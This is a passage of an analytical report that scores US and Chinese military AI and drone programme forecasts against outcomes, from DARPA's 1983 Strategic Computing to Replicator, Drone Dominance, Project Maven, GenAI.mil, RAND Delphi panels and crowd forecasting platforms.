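The dozen or so insiders who spoke to The Washington Times, many of them anonymously, gave different reasons for the shortfall, and most of them blamed someone else:

- Industry sources said DIU favoured companies new to defence, some of which had only prototypes.
- Others in industry said the procurement system could not turn contracts into fielded drones within two years.
- A former official said the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" because it had begun under Joe Biden.
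- Another former official said the military services bought fewer drones than expected during the change of administration, so DIU had to make up the difference.
- Several described rivalry between DIU and the services, which had to contribute to a programme they did not control.
- Some mentioned natural disasters, including wildfires in California.

The Pentagon announced Replicator's second group of drones in November 2024, fifteen months after Hicks's speech, which left the manufacturers nine months to deliver. The schedule was already very tight before anyone knew how the new administration would treat the programme, though the change of government may have made things worse. Fires can explain a delay at a few factories but not a shortfall of at least half.

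An opinion article in Defense One (2026) blamed the lack of a permanent home and steady funding, along with criticism in Congress over slow progress. This fits the services' reluctance, because DIU could sign contracts for drones but the services would have to train people to use them and pay for replacements. Members of Congress also complained that they could not get information about the programme, which would have given them little reason to protect it.

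### A budget 242 times as large

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to US Special Operations Command, where a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) absorbed it by the end of the year. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 242 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

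Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) described the prospects for such a bill as dim. If Congress approved only the regular money, the group would get less than 2% of the request, though more than four times its 2026 budget.

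By June the Pentagon was preparing for that outcome. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones. The Senate's appropriators have since written a bill that moves nearly $69 billion the administration had requested as one-time money into the regular budget (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). That is about a fifth of the $350 billion the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation, and drones have to share it with missile defence and other priorities.

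Officials have also described the money in different ways. One told Task & Purpose that it would cover all unmanned work, including procurement, training and upkeep, but the Pentagon requested it as research and development funding. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped to present the budget, as saying that with such money "you just typically don't buy a large lot of one particular thing". The group has announced no number of drones and no delivery date. A critic could say the Pentagon learned from Replicator not to publish a number. Without one, nobody can calculate the ratio of delivered to promised drones.

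Responsibility for Replicator's work has kept moving. On 1 July 2026 the Pentagon put DAWG, DIU and its counter-drone task force under a new manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the deputy secretary (Seapower Magazine, *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would buy drones as well as direct their use (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). If the command opens on time, it will be the fourth body to take on Replicator's work in about four years.

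*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the new command and 1 October 2027 for its initial operational capability. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The October date is fairly easy to meet because the Pentagon will judge when the headquarters is ready, and Cyber Command similarly met its own dates for forming teams. Meeting it would be little evidence of how many drones the troops have.

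### Drone Dominance and its shrinking target

The Drone Dominance Program buys small one-way attack drones, mostly first-person-view (FPV) models, through four competitions called Gauntlets. Soldiers fly the entrants' drones, and the companies that do best get orders. In December 2025 the plan was to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 drones over two years. The price per drone would fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders grew from 30,000 to 150,000 drones per round, according to Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

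Ten weeks later, in their Senate testimony, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz (2026) promised "over 200,000 drones by January 2028" for $1.1 billion. The new minimum was 41% lower than the December figure, though the budget was slightly larger. The programme would therefore look much better if graded against the February testimony than against the December goal.

The wording also changed from purchasing the drones to fielding them, which is harder. West and Metz intended to purchase them by January 2028. By June the Pentagon intended to field them "by 2027", according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026).

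The first Drone Dominance competition ended in March 2026. Eleven companies qualified for orders, and the Pentagon wanted half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Only Neros had delivered its full order, 2,400 drones, by July. By 25 August, over five months after the competition, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Two more companies had finished by then, and the other eight had delivered about 45% of their orders.

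Some of these drones had not yet passed inspection. In an earlier count, Breaking Defense found that the Pentagon had accepted only 1,040 of the 2,400 drones Neros had shipped, and none of the 560 from the other companies. In late August, the Pentagon still had not accepted any of the 2,000 from Ukrainian Defense Drones, one of the companies that had completed deliveries, so the tracker's "delivered" column is an upper limit on how many drones were ready for units to use.

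A shortage of parts most likely caused the delay. American law keeps Chinese components out of military drones, and few Western factories make motors, batteries, sensors and flight electronics in large numbers. Ukraine's manufacturers can use Chinese parts. Neros did better partly because it had already specialised in mass production and had just filled an Army order.

The organisers expected this. West and Metz warned the Senate in February that the orders might strain American suppliers, and the programme was partly meant to create demand that would persuade companies to build factories. The delivery schedule was therefore both a plan and a way to put pressure on industry, much like the goals Congress set for unmanned aircraft and vehicles in 2000. The government has since started to fund the missing capacity directly, including through an $800 million loan to the drone maker PDW to produce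 components.

Drone performance has improved faster than deliveries. In the first competition, only 24% of the drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, held at Fort Carson in Colorado in August, all 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. One of them, Perennial Autonomy, ranked first in long-distance strikes, although it had delivered none of its first-round drones by late August.

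### Delivered over promised

| Programme | Promised | Delivered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | "Multiple thousands" (at least 2,000) by August 2025 | Hundreds | 0.1 to 0.5 at most |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | No public number | Not published | None possible |
| Drone Dominance, first round, against the plan | 30,000 by July 2026 | 13,440 by 25 August | 0.45 |
| Drone Dominance, first round, against orders | 22,320 within four and a half months | 13,440 by 25 August | 0.60 |
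| Drone Dominance, whole programme | Over 200,000 by January 2028 | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 | Under 0.07, not yet due |

The Pentagon's own summary for 2026 is more flattering. On 4 November it announced that it had supplied more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to American forces in the Middle East that year, for about $782 million (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). About 94% were counter-drone systems, and the rest were more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 unmanned boats and submarines. The attack drones and vessels are closer than FPV drones to what Replicator promised, since they can strike at long range or operate at sea, but about 1,400 in a year is still short of 2,000.

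On a more generous reading, which counts any small attack drone, the Pentagon had thousands of cheap drones by the summer of 2026. That was about three years after Hicks's speech instead of two, a slip ratio of 1.5, which is good by the standards of American weapon programmes. However, most of those drones came from a different programme and cost a small fraction of the price Replicator's budget implied.

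The 2028 goal will be much harder to meet. Companies delivered about 2,400 drones a month between the first competition and late August, and would have to average about 11,500 a month after that to reach 200,000 by January 2028. The third competition is due around February 2027 and the fourth about six months after the third ends, so the last and largest orders would come in autumn 2027. Even if companies kept to the first round's schedule of four and a half months, which most of them have missed, some of those drones would arrive in 2028. The Pentagon could still order 200,000 drones by its deadline, but it is unlikely to have fielded them by then.

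## Military AI programmes with dates attached, from 1983 to today

DARPA in 1983, Project Maven in 2017 and a US national commission in 2021 all promised military AI by a certain date before Replicator did. China's armed forces have also worked to published dates since the 2000s. Maven delivered its first software a few weeks early, while some of DARPA's 1983 goals took about forty years.

### Strategic Computing, 1983

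DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was a ten-year, billion-dollar attempt to build machine intelligence and show the armed services what it could do for them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists one demonstration project per service: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. All three relied on shared research into chips, parallel computers, vision, speech and reasoning software.

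*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history, traces this design to a disagreement inside DARPA. Robert Kahn, who ran computing research, wanted to develop the general technology first, while Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted demonstrations that would impress Congress. According to the Good Science Project, the engineer Clinton Kelly helped outline the three applications around what he and others expected Kahn's research to produce. Each application's schedule therefore depended on a second forecast, that the underlying research would be ready in time.

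| Application | Goal in 1983 | Result by about 1993 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Plan a route across country, find targets and report them | Followed roads on a test site at up to about 20 km/h; drove short distances off-road at walking pace | Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but the US Army has no such reconnaissance vehicle in regular service |
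| Pilot's associate | Monitor the aircraft, assess threats and suggest tactics | Worked in simulators | An Army version flew on an Apache helicopter in the late 1990s |
| Battle management | Combine uncertain reports, predict events, and propose and explain options | The Pacific Fleet's headquarters used planning aids that did part of this | Maven now does much of it |

*The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes how separate vision, navigator and pilot subsystems shared the driving in the vehicle's first public test. That year the vehicle covered a kilometre of straight road at 3 km/h, and by 1987 it was avoiding obstacles on a winding course. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted much of the AI research and cut its funding sharply, and DARPA soon stopped holding the big demonstrations.

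The programme did better in its research. By 1988 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise continuous speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and the work on parallel computers led to a larger federal supercomputing programme. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, DARPA's contractors quickly built DART, a tool for planning the movement of troops and cargo. It was one of the most useful military results, though it was not among the three applications. Victor Reis, a DARPA director, later said DART had repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

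Roland and Shiman put much of the blame on poor connections between the layers. The applications needed working systems before the research was ready, so their builders used whatever they could get. *ARPA and SCI*, a long review of their book, argues that many of the goals were premature and that better management could not have changed this. The vehicle supports the review's argument. DARPA's planners estimated that its vision system needed 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when ordinary computers managed 30 to 40 million. The car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005 carried six processors that together ran at about 10 billion cycles a second. The planners were roughly right about the computing power but expected it more than a decade too early.

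Battle management had the longest delay. If Maven's current version counts as the system DARPA described, that system took just over forty years instead of ten, a slip ratio above 4.

### Project Maven, 2017

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to drone video, because analysts could watch only a fraction of the footage. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports three predictions that its chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, made that July and that can now be checked. He said that the Pentagon would field the software by the end of 2017, that an analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and that AI would not be choosing targets in combat "any time soon".

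Allen (2017), a defence analyst, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the software reached analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State in early December. Maven took a little over seven months from April, against a planned eight, a slip ratio of about 0.9. It began with six staff and cost about $70 million. The team chose a narrow task in which mistakes would rarely be disastrous, started with 38 types of object, and gave early versions to analysts so that they could report errors. People had to label more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software.

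Cukor gave no date for doubling or tripling an analyst's output, and there is no direct measure of it. The nearest evidence is in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. That is a far larger gain than Cukor promised, but it compares an exercise with a war, and it concerns targeting, while his forecast was about analysts watching video. The journalist Katrina Manson reported in 2024 that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

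Cukor's 2017 forecast about target selection is still literally correct. Maven puts a box around a possible target, ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike it, and passes the order on, but a person has to confirm each step. His listeners at the time would probably have expected people to do much more of the work themselves.

Maven has also changed from a tool for scanning video into a platform that combines many kinds of data on one map. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

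| Date | Users of Maven Smart System |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | About 5,000 |
| May 2025 | About 20,000 |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 |

The first two figures come from Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, and the others from Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The number of users has doubled about every seven months since May 2025, close to the six months Palantir claims. Much of the demand came from the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

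Maven took much longer to reach routine use than first use. By March 2026 every American combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a programme of record, with its own stable place in the budget, by the end of September. It had taken almost nine years to get that far. According to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026), the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level only on 1 October. A forecaster in 2017 would have been right to predict fielding within a year but wrong to predict routine use within five.

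CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures also reflect how many aircraft and missiles were available and how long planners had been preparing target lists, and they don't show how many of the targets were correctly chosen.

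Allen expected the first success to "spawn a hundred copycats". In 2021 the Pentagon listed 685 AI projects, and GAO found the list incomplete, so he was right if starting a project counts. Copying Maven's method was harder. In January 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Maven's staff had supervised their contractors but had not written down how they did it.

### The "AI-ready" military of 2025

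In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created, published a 756-page report with hundreds of recommendations for making the Pentagon "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, Maven's founder, was vice chair. The 2025 date was a target meant to speed up the government, which NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* says was "a long way" from ready.

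NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* sets the goal that troops should have basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software they need to use AI in training, exercises and operations. It also sets two earlier deadlines. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* also recommends $8 billion for defence AI research.

| Part of the goal | Due | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance goals for AI and digital readiness | End of 2021 | An adoption strategy in November 2023 described outcomes but set few numerical thresholds | Missed |
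| Architecture for a joint warfighting network | End of 2021 | No framework to guide the network in April 2025 | Missed |
| Basic digital literacy | 2025 | Large gaps in workforce planning and training | Probably missed |
| Access to AI software | 2025 | Chatbots on most staff computers from 9 December 2025 | Met for unclassified work |
| $8 billion for defence AI research | 2025 | The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI | About 0.2 |

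The literacy goal is hard to score as the commission worded it, because nobody published a test of basic digital literacy. The closest audit, a GAO report from December 2023, covered specialists and found that the Pentagon had neither fully defined nor fully identified its AI workforce. The Pentagon was therefore unlikely to know how many of its other employees needed training.

Some officials would consider the network score too harsh. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks said a first working version of the joint command network already existed. But GAO assessed whether the Pentagon had a plan against which it could measure progress, which is closer to the architecture the commission requested. The amount spent on research is also uncertain, because the Pentagon funds AI within many programmes that are not labelled as AI.

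Earlier audits suggest the target was unrealistic from the start. In June 2020 the inspector general found that the Pentagon's AI centre had not finished a framework for governing AI projects, and that the services protected their AI data inconsistently. The commission was asking the department to move from that position to using AI throughout the force in less than five years.

The Pentagon has expanded access to AI faster than oversight of it. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases staff knew of no requirement that matched the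 department's principles for responsible AI, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would keep monitoring the output. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across the department.

### China's goals for 2020, 2027 and 2035

Chinese leaders set dates for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as political targets and publish no numbers for them. They describe three overlapping stages of modernisation: mechanisation (equipping units with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft), informatisation (linking them through computers and networks) and "intelligentisation" (using AI).

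| Target | What Beijing promised | What Beijing claims | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Basically complete mechanisation, with major progress in informatisation | Achieved, November 2020 | Much new equipment, but many units still had old designs |
| 2027 | The PLA's centenary goal, with no published definition | Under way | Rapid growth in capability, and corruption at the top |
| 2035 | Basically complete modernisation | Under way | Not yet due |

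The 2020 mechanisation target appeared in a defence white paper that Beijing issued at the start of 2009. In another white paper, in July 2019, Beijing said the PLA had yet to complete mechanisation. In November 2020 a defence ministry spokesman said it had "basically" done so. The PLA received a great deal of equipment in those years, but its ground forces still had tanks based on a Soviet design of the 1940s. The word "basically" allowed Beijing to declare success whether or not mechanisation was complete. An outside grader could reasonably give the goal half a mark for equipment.

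Learning to use the equipment took longer. Since about 2015 the PLA's newspapers have complained of "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. These complaints are useful evidence because the army has little reason to invent them, though editors may exaggerate a fault to encourage officers to correct it.

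Before 2017, Chinese plans put the completion of a modern force around the middle of the century. Xi Jinping moved basic modernisation forward to 2035. In October 2020 the Communist Party added a target for 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding. Beijing has never said what the PLA must be able to do by then, but American officials say the target concerns Taiwan. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to do so. Commentators often omit that qualification and treat a target for readiness as a forecast of war.

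The Pentagon's annual reports on China give mixed evidence about whether the PLA will meet its 2027 goals. The December 2024 edition warned that corruption may have disrupted progress, but the edition a year later concluded that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In January 2026 Beijing announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general. Losing commanders could leave the PLA less ready to fight even if its equipment arrives on schedule.

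Outside forecasters have also underestimated China. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile of nuclear warheads in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade. By the Pentagon's later estimates, the stockpile doubled in about two years and passed 600 by mid-2024. Part of the rise may reflect better intelligence rather than new warheads.

The PLA has no dated target specifically for AI that outsiders could check. Reuters found a dozen PLA purchasing notices in 2025 that named models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such notices show that units want the software, but not how many have it or use it.

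### Chatbots and agents in 2025 and 2026

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop reported that staff were told to use the tool daily before the department had issued comprehensive guidance or provided formal training.

Use of GenAI.mil grew very fast and then slowed. Before the platform, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. The platform passed a million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It reached 1.5 million by 12 June (DefenseScoop, 2026) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Officials still gave the figure as 1.7 million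 in late September, 57% of a workforce of about 3 million.

The number of regular users is much lower and much less certain. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described all 1.5 million as daily users. In September James Mazol, a senior research official, said about 500,000 people used GenAI.mil "pretty much every day" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That is about 17% of the workforce. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gives 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May, or about 44 each. That averages roughly 350,000 prompts a day over the first five and a half months, so 1.5 million daily users in June is hard to believe.

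In the same week in September, another official claimed more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). This conflicts with the figure of 1.7 million people ever having used the platform, unless that figure was out of date or the two officials were counting different things. The addition of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August may have brought in new users. OpenAI had said in June that ChatGPT would arrive in "early July", so even installing a finished commercial product took about eight weeks longer than promised.

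Known uses are mostly office work. Staff write job descriptions and reports to Congress, search policy documents and prepare contracts. They have also built agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Officials counted 100,000 agents by April and "hundreds of thousands" by June, but neither count measures how many are still in use. CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, says many tasks now take days instead of months, but no auditor has tested this. Stanley's main worry is computing capacity, which he said the department lacks.

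Combat systems also use language models. CSIS reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on a single supplier and could not easily switch. A contract dispute can therefore reverse adoption even when the software works.

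Allied forces publish much less. NATO (2026) announced that its version of Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. This shows that the system works, but not how many staff use it. In March 2025 the *Guardian* and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, was training a chatbot-like model on intercepted Palestinian conversations.

None of the forecasts graded so far gave a date or a number for general-purpose chatbots in armed forces, so their spread counts as a missed development. The NSCAI came closest in 2021, when it expected AI to reach "back-office support" as well as combat and asked for software access across the force. It did not foresee that commercial chatbots would supply most of that access. Even after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Pentagon started cautiously, with a task force to study generative AI in 2023 and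 an experimental Air Force chatbot in 2024. The 1983 plan described commanders talking to computers in ordinary English and predicted that DARPA's research would make this possible within about ten years. Private companies achieved it almost forty years after the plan was published.

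## Expert panels, officer surveys and crowd forecasts

Most of the forecasts graded so far came from a single author, service or programme office. Researchers have also combined many people's judgements through anonymous expert panels, surveys of serving officers and websites where volunteers estimate the probability of events. Averaging cancels out some individual errors, but not errors that everyone shares. Very few of these exercises have asked when armed forces would field a weapon, and fewer still have published scores.

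### RAND's 1964 panels

In a Delphi exercise, an organiser sends questionnaires to experts, who answer separately and anonymously. The organiser then sends them a summary of the answers and asks them to reconsider, usually several times. Anonymity should prevent a famous or persuasive expert from swaying the rest.

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is RAND's best-known use of the Delphi method and looked up to fifty years ahead. It had six panels, one of them on weapons. Of about 150 people approached, 82 took part. Half of them were RAND staff or consultants, and only one was a military officer.

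Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel, for example, first proposed possible breakthroughs and then estimated how likely each was to happen in successive periods. The organisers used these answers to work out the year by which each person gave a breakthrough an even chance of happening. They reported the median year and the range that held the middle half of the answers. In later rounds they asked dissenters for their reasons and showed those reasons to the whole panel.

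The weapons panel proposed 58 developments and dropped 26 of them as infeasible or ineffective. For most of the other 32, members gave three dates for operational readiness: one if work continued as it was, one if the government ordered a crash programme, and the one they actually expected. They thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons. The expected dates were spread about 40% more widely than the dates for continued work, because members also had to guess whether the government would speed up the work. Few other forecasts separate political from engineering uncertainty in this way.

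The table shows grades for ten forecasts about weapons, automation and technologies with military uses. Where Gordon and Helmer give a range, it appears in brackets. Dates marked "by" come from their descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000.

| Forecast | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed inspection and destruction of satellites | 1967 (1967–70) | A Soviet interceptor destroyed a target satellite in 1968 |
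| Global satellite communications | 1968 (1967–70) | Achieved in 1969 |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 (1970–77) | Partly; small aircraft without transponders still escape it |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–97) | Partly, in companies |
| Effective ground-launched defence against intercontinental missiles | By 1984 | One American site opened in 1975 and closed within months |
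| Highly automated ground combat | By 1984 | Artillery units had computers, but robot sentries were still on trial in 2010 |
| Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers | By 1984 | The US Navy first deployed a laser weapon on a ship in 2014 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power station yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Not before the mid-2020s |
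| Military control of the weather | By 2000 | American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos from 1967 to 1972, with doubtful effect; a 1977 treaty banned the practice |

Only the first two came true close to the predicted date. Both were space projects that governments had already funded, and Gordon and Helmer thought firm timetables explained why their space panel agreed so closely about the near future. Most of the other forecasts were decades too early.

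Some weapons worked but never became a normal part of the American arsenal. Three of the first eleven items on the weapons list were incapacitating or lethal chemical and biological agents. The United States already had usable biological weapons when President Nixon renounced them in 1969. A forecast that American units would keep such weapons would have failed within five years, even though they were technically ready as forecast.

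The final list also omits guided bombs, unmanned aircraft and attacks on computers. Its closest entry to a guided bomb is the use of lasers as "illuminators", listed four years before American crews first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat.

### When experts converge on the wrong date

The panels agreed more as the rounds went on. For questions asked more than once, the range between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original width. Closer agreement did not always make the forecasts more accurate, as the IQ question shows. In the first round, many answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then made the wording more precise, and the middle half of answers fell between 1985 and 2025. In the last round, after another clarification, the range was 1984 to 2000. The earlier, wider range came much closer to including the real date.

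Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reports that accuracy rises with repeated rounds wherever researchers can check it. But the RAND experiments it describes used easily verified information, so some members of the group may already have known roughly the right answer. Nobody in 1964 knew when a laser weapon would enter service, and the experts could not learn this from one another's guesses.

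Harold Sackman, also writing for RAND, was much harsher in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted properly tested questionnaires to replace it. For *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast reviewed their own predictions. They judged the forecasts too optimistic, and many had become disillusioned with the project.

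RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), is more favorable. Bauman writes that many of the 1964 predictions came true, including artificial organs and automatic translation. The article covers only a few of the predictions and mostly ignores the predicted dates, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had asked for a single date for things that develop gradually. Muehlhauser's example of an unscorable forecast, the central data store with "wide access", comes from their study. In the weapons panel, 36% of participants answered only one questionnaire, so some of the convergence may reflect who dropped out.

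### What American officers thought of transformation

The 1964 study asked almost no officers, although officers largely decide whether a new weapon becomes routine. In the early 2000s Thomas Mahnken of Johns Hopkins University and James FitzSimonds of the US Naval War College surveyed American officers about the revolution in military affairs, which the Pentagon by then called transformation. They published the results at length in *The Limits of Transformation*. Their journal article, *Revolutionary Ambivalence*, gives the central finding that officers were open to change in the abstract but did not appear to support many of the specific changes it would involve. Mahnken and FitzSimonds thought this helped explain why the Pentagon was making so little progress.

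The survey measured attitudes and gave no dates or probabilities, so it cannot be given a Brier score. But it implied that reforms popular as slogans would stall once they threatened particular equipment or careers. The Air Force's later doubts about unmanned bombers and fighters fit that prediction well.

The Army is a harder test. Mahnken and FitzSimonds (2004), in *Tread-Heads or Technophiles?*, wrote that it had committed itself to the most dramatic change of any service. Future Combat Systems was the centrepiece of that change, and its technical problems would probably have made it fail even if every officer had supported it.

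Attitudes can also change quickly once people need a technology, as they did with GPS in the Gulf War and surveillance drones in Iraq. A survey taken before a war therefore gives some evidence of peacetime resistance, but much less of what officers will want when they are fighting.

### Crowd forecasts of contracts and autonomous weapons

Forecasting platforms collect opinions as numbers that anyone can score. Their reputation rests largely on a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2010 to 2014. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it every year by combining the forecasts of a large, varied group. The tournament was about geopolitics, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts are for weapons.

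Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched a crowd forecasting platform for technology and security, called Foretell, in 2020. It later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed but left an archive. The table lists three of the platform's questions and one from Metaculus, another forecasting website.

| Question | Crowd's forecast | Outcome | Score |
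|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon grants for AI research, July to September 2020 | $94.6 million on average | $41.3 million | 2.3 times too high |
| Pentagon contracts for AI research, July to December 2020 | 35% for $400–500 million, 33% for more, 32% for less | $400–500 million | Brier score 0.117 |
| Will the US military acknowledge that an autonomous drone has attacked a person within a year? (forecasts from late 2021) | 0% | No acknowledgement | About 0 |
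| How many of the top ten AI companies will pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons? (2018) | 6.23 | 2 | 3.1 times too high |

The contracts result comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), in which 83 forecasters chose among five spending ranges. Giving each range 20% would have scored 0.16, so the crowd did better than chance. However, the forecasters could revise their forecasts until 7 December, when 87% of the period had passed. The grants figures come from the Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021), which repeated the question for a later period.

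The drone question has the best score but is the least informative. *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone*, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, used the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon and required a statement by someone with authority to speak. These rules make the question easy to settle, but a secret attack or an attack by another country would count as "no". A forecaster can earn a near-perfect score on such questions by assuming that nothing dramatic will happen or that nobody will admit it. The initiative's archive still marks one scored period as awaiting a formal ruling.

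The Metaculus crowd made a different mistake in *Of the top 10 AI companies* (2018), overestimating the industry's restraint. Its 96 forecasters expected most leading companies to promise not to build such weapons, but only two had done so by November 2018. This error is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that relies on companies refusing military work.

CSET also compared experts with the crowd. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, surveyed 17 people from the Pentagon, universities and technology companies about relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Ten expected relations to improve within five years, five expected no change and two expected them to get worse.

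Those general attitudes strongly predicted the experts' answers on one question. The optimists expected the Pentagon's yearly contracts with Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to reach $1.9 billion by mid-2024, while the other experts and the crowd expected $1.4 billion. But the crowd was more optimistic than either group of experts about the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that later ran Replicator. The crowd expected 19.6 of the unit's prototypes to move into further use in 2023, up from 11 in 2020, while the experts expected about 15. Page published all these forecasts before the results were in.

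The five years covered by the experts' forecast have now passed. The majority's view that relations between the Pentagon and technology companies would improve looks right, although "improve" is too vague to score firmly. Google left Project Maven in 2018 but later supplied the first chatbot on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that relations with individual companies can still break down.

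Most longer-range forecasts have not yet resolved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022) collected predictions from Metaculus's best forecasters about risks including the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Most of these predictions extend about five years, to 2027.

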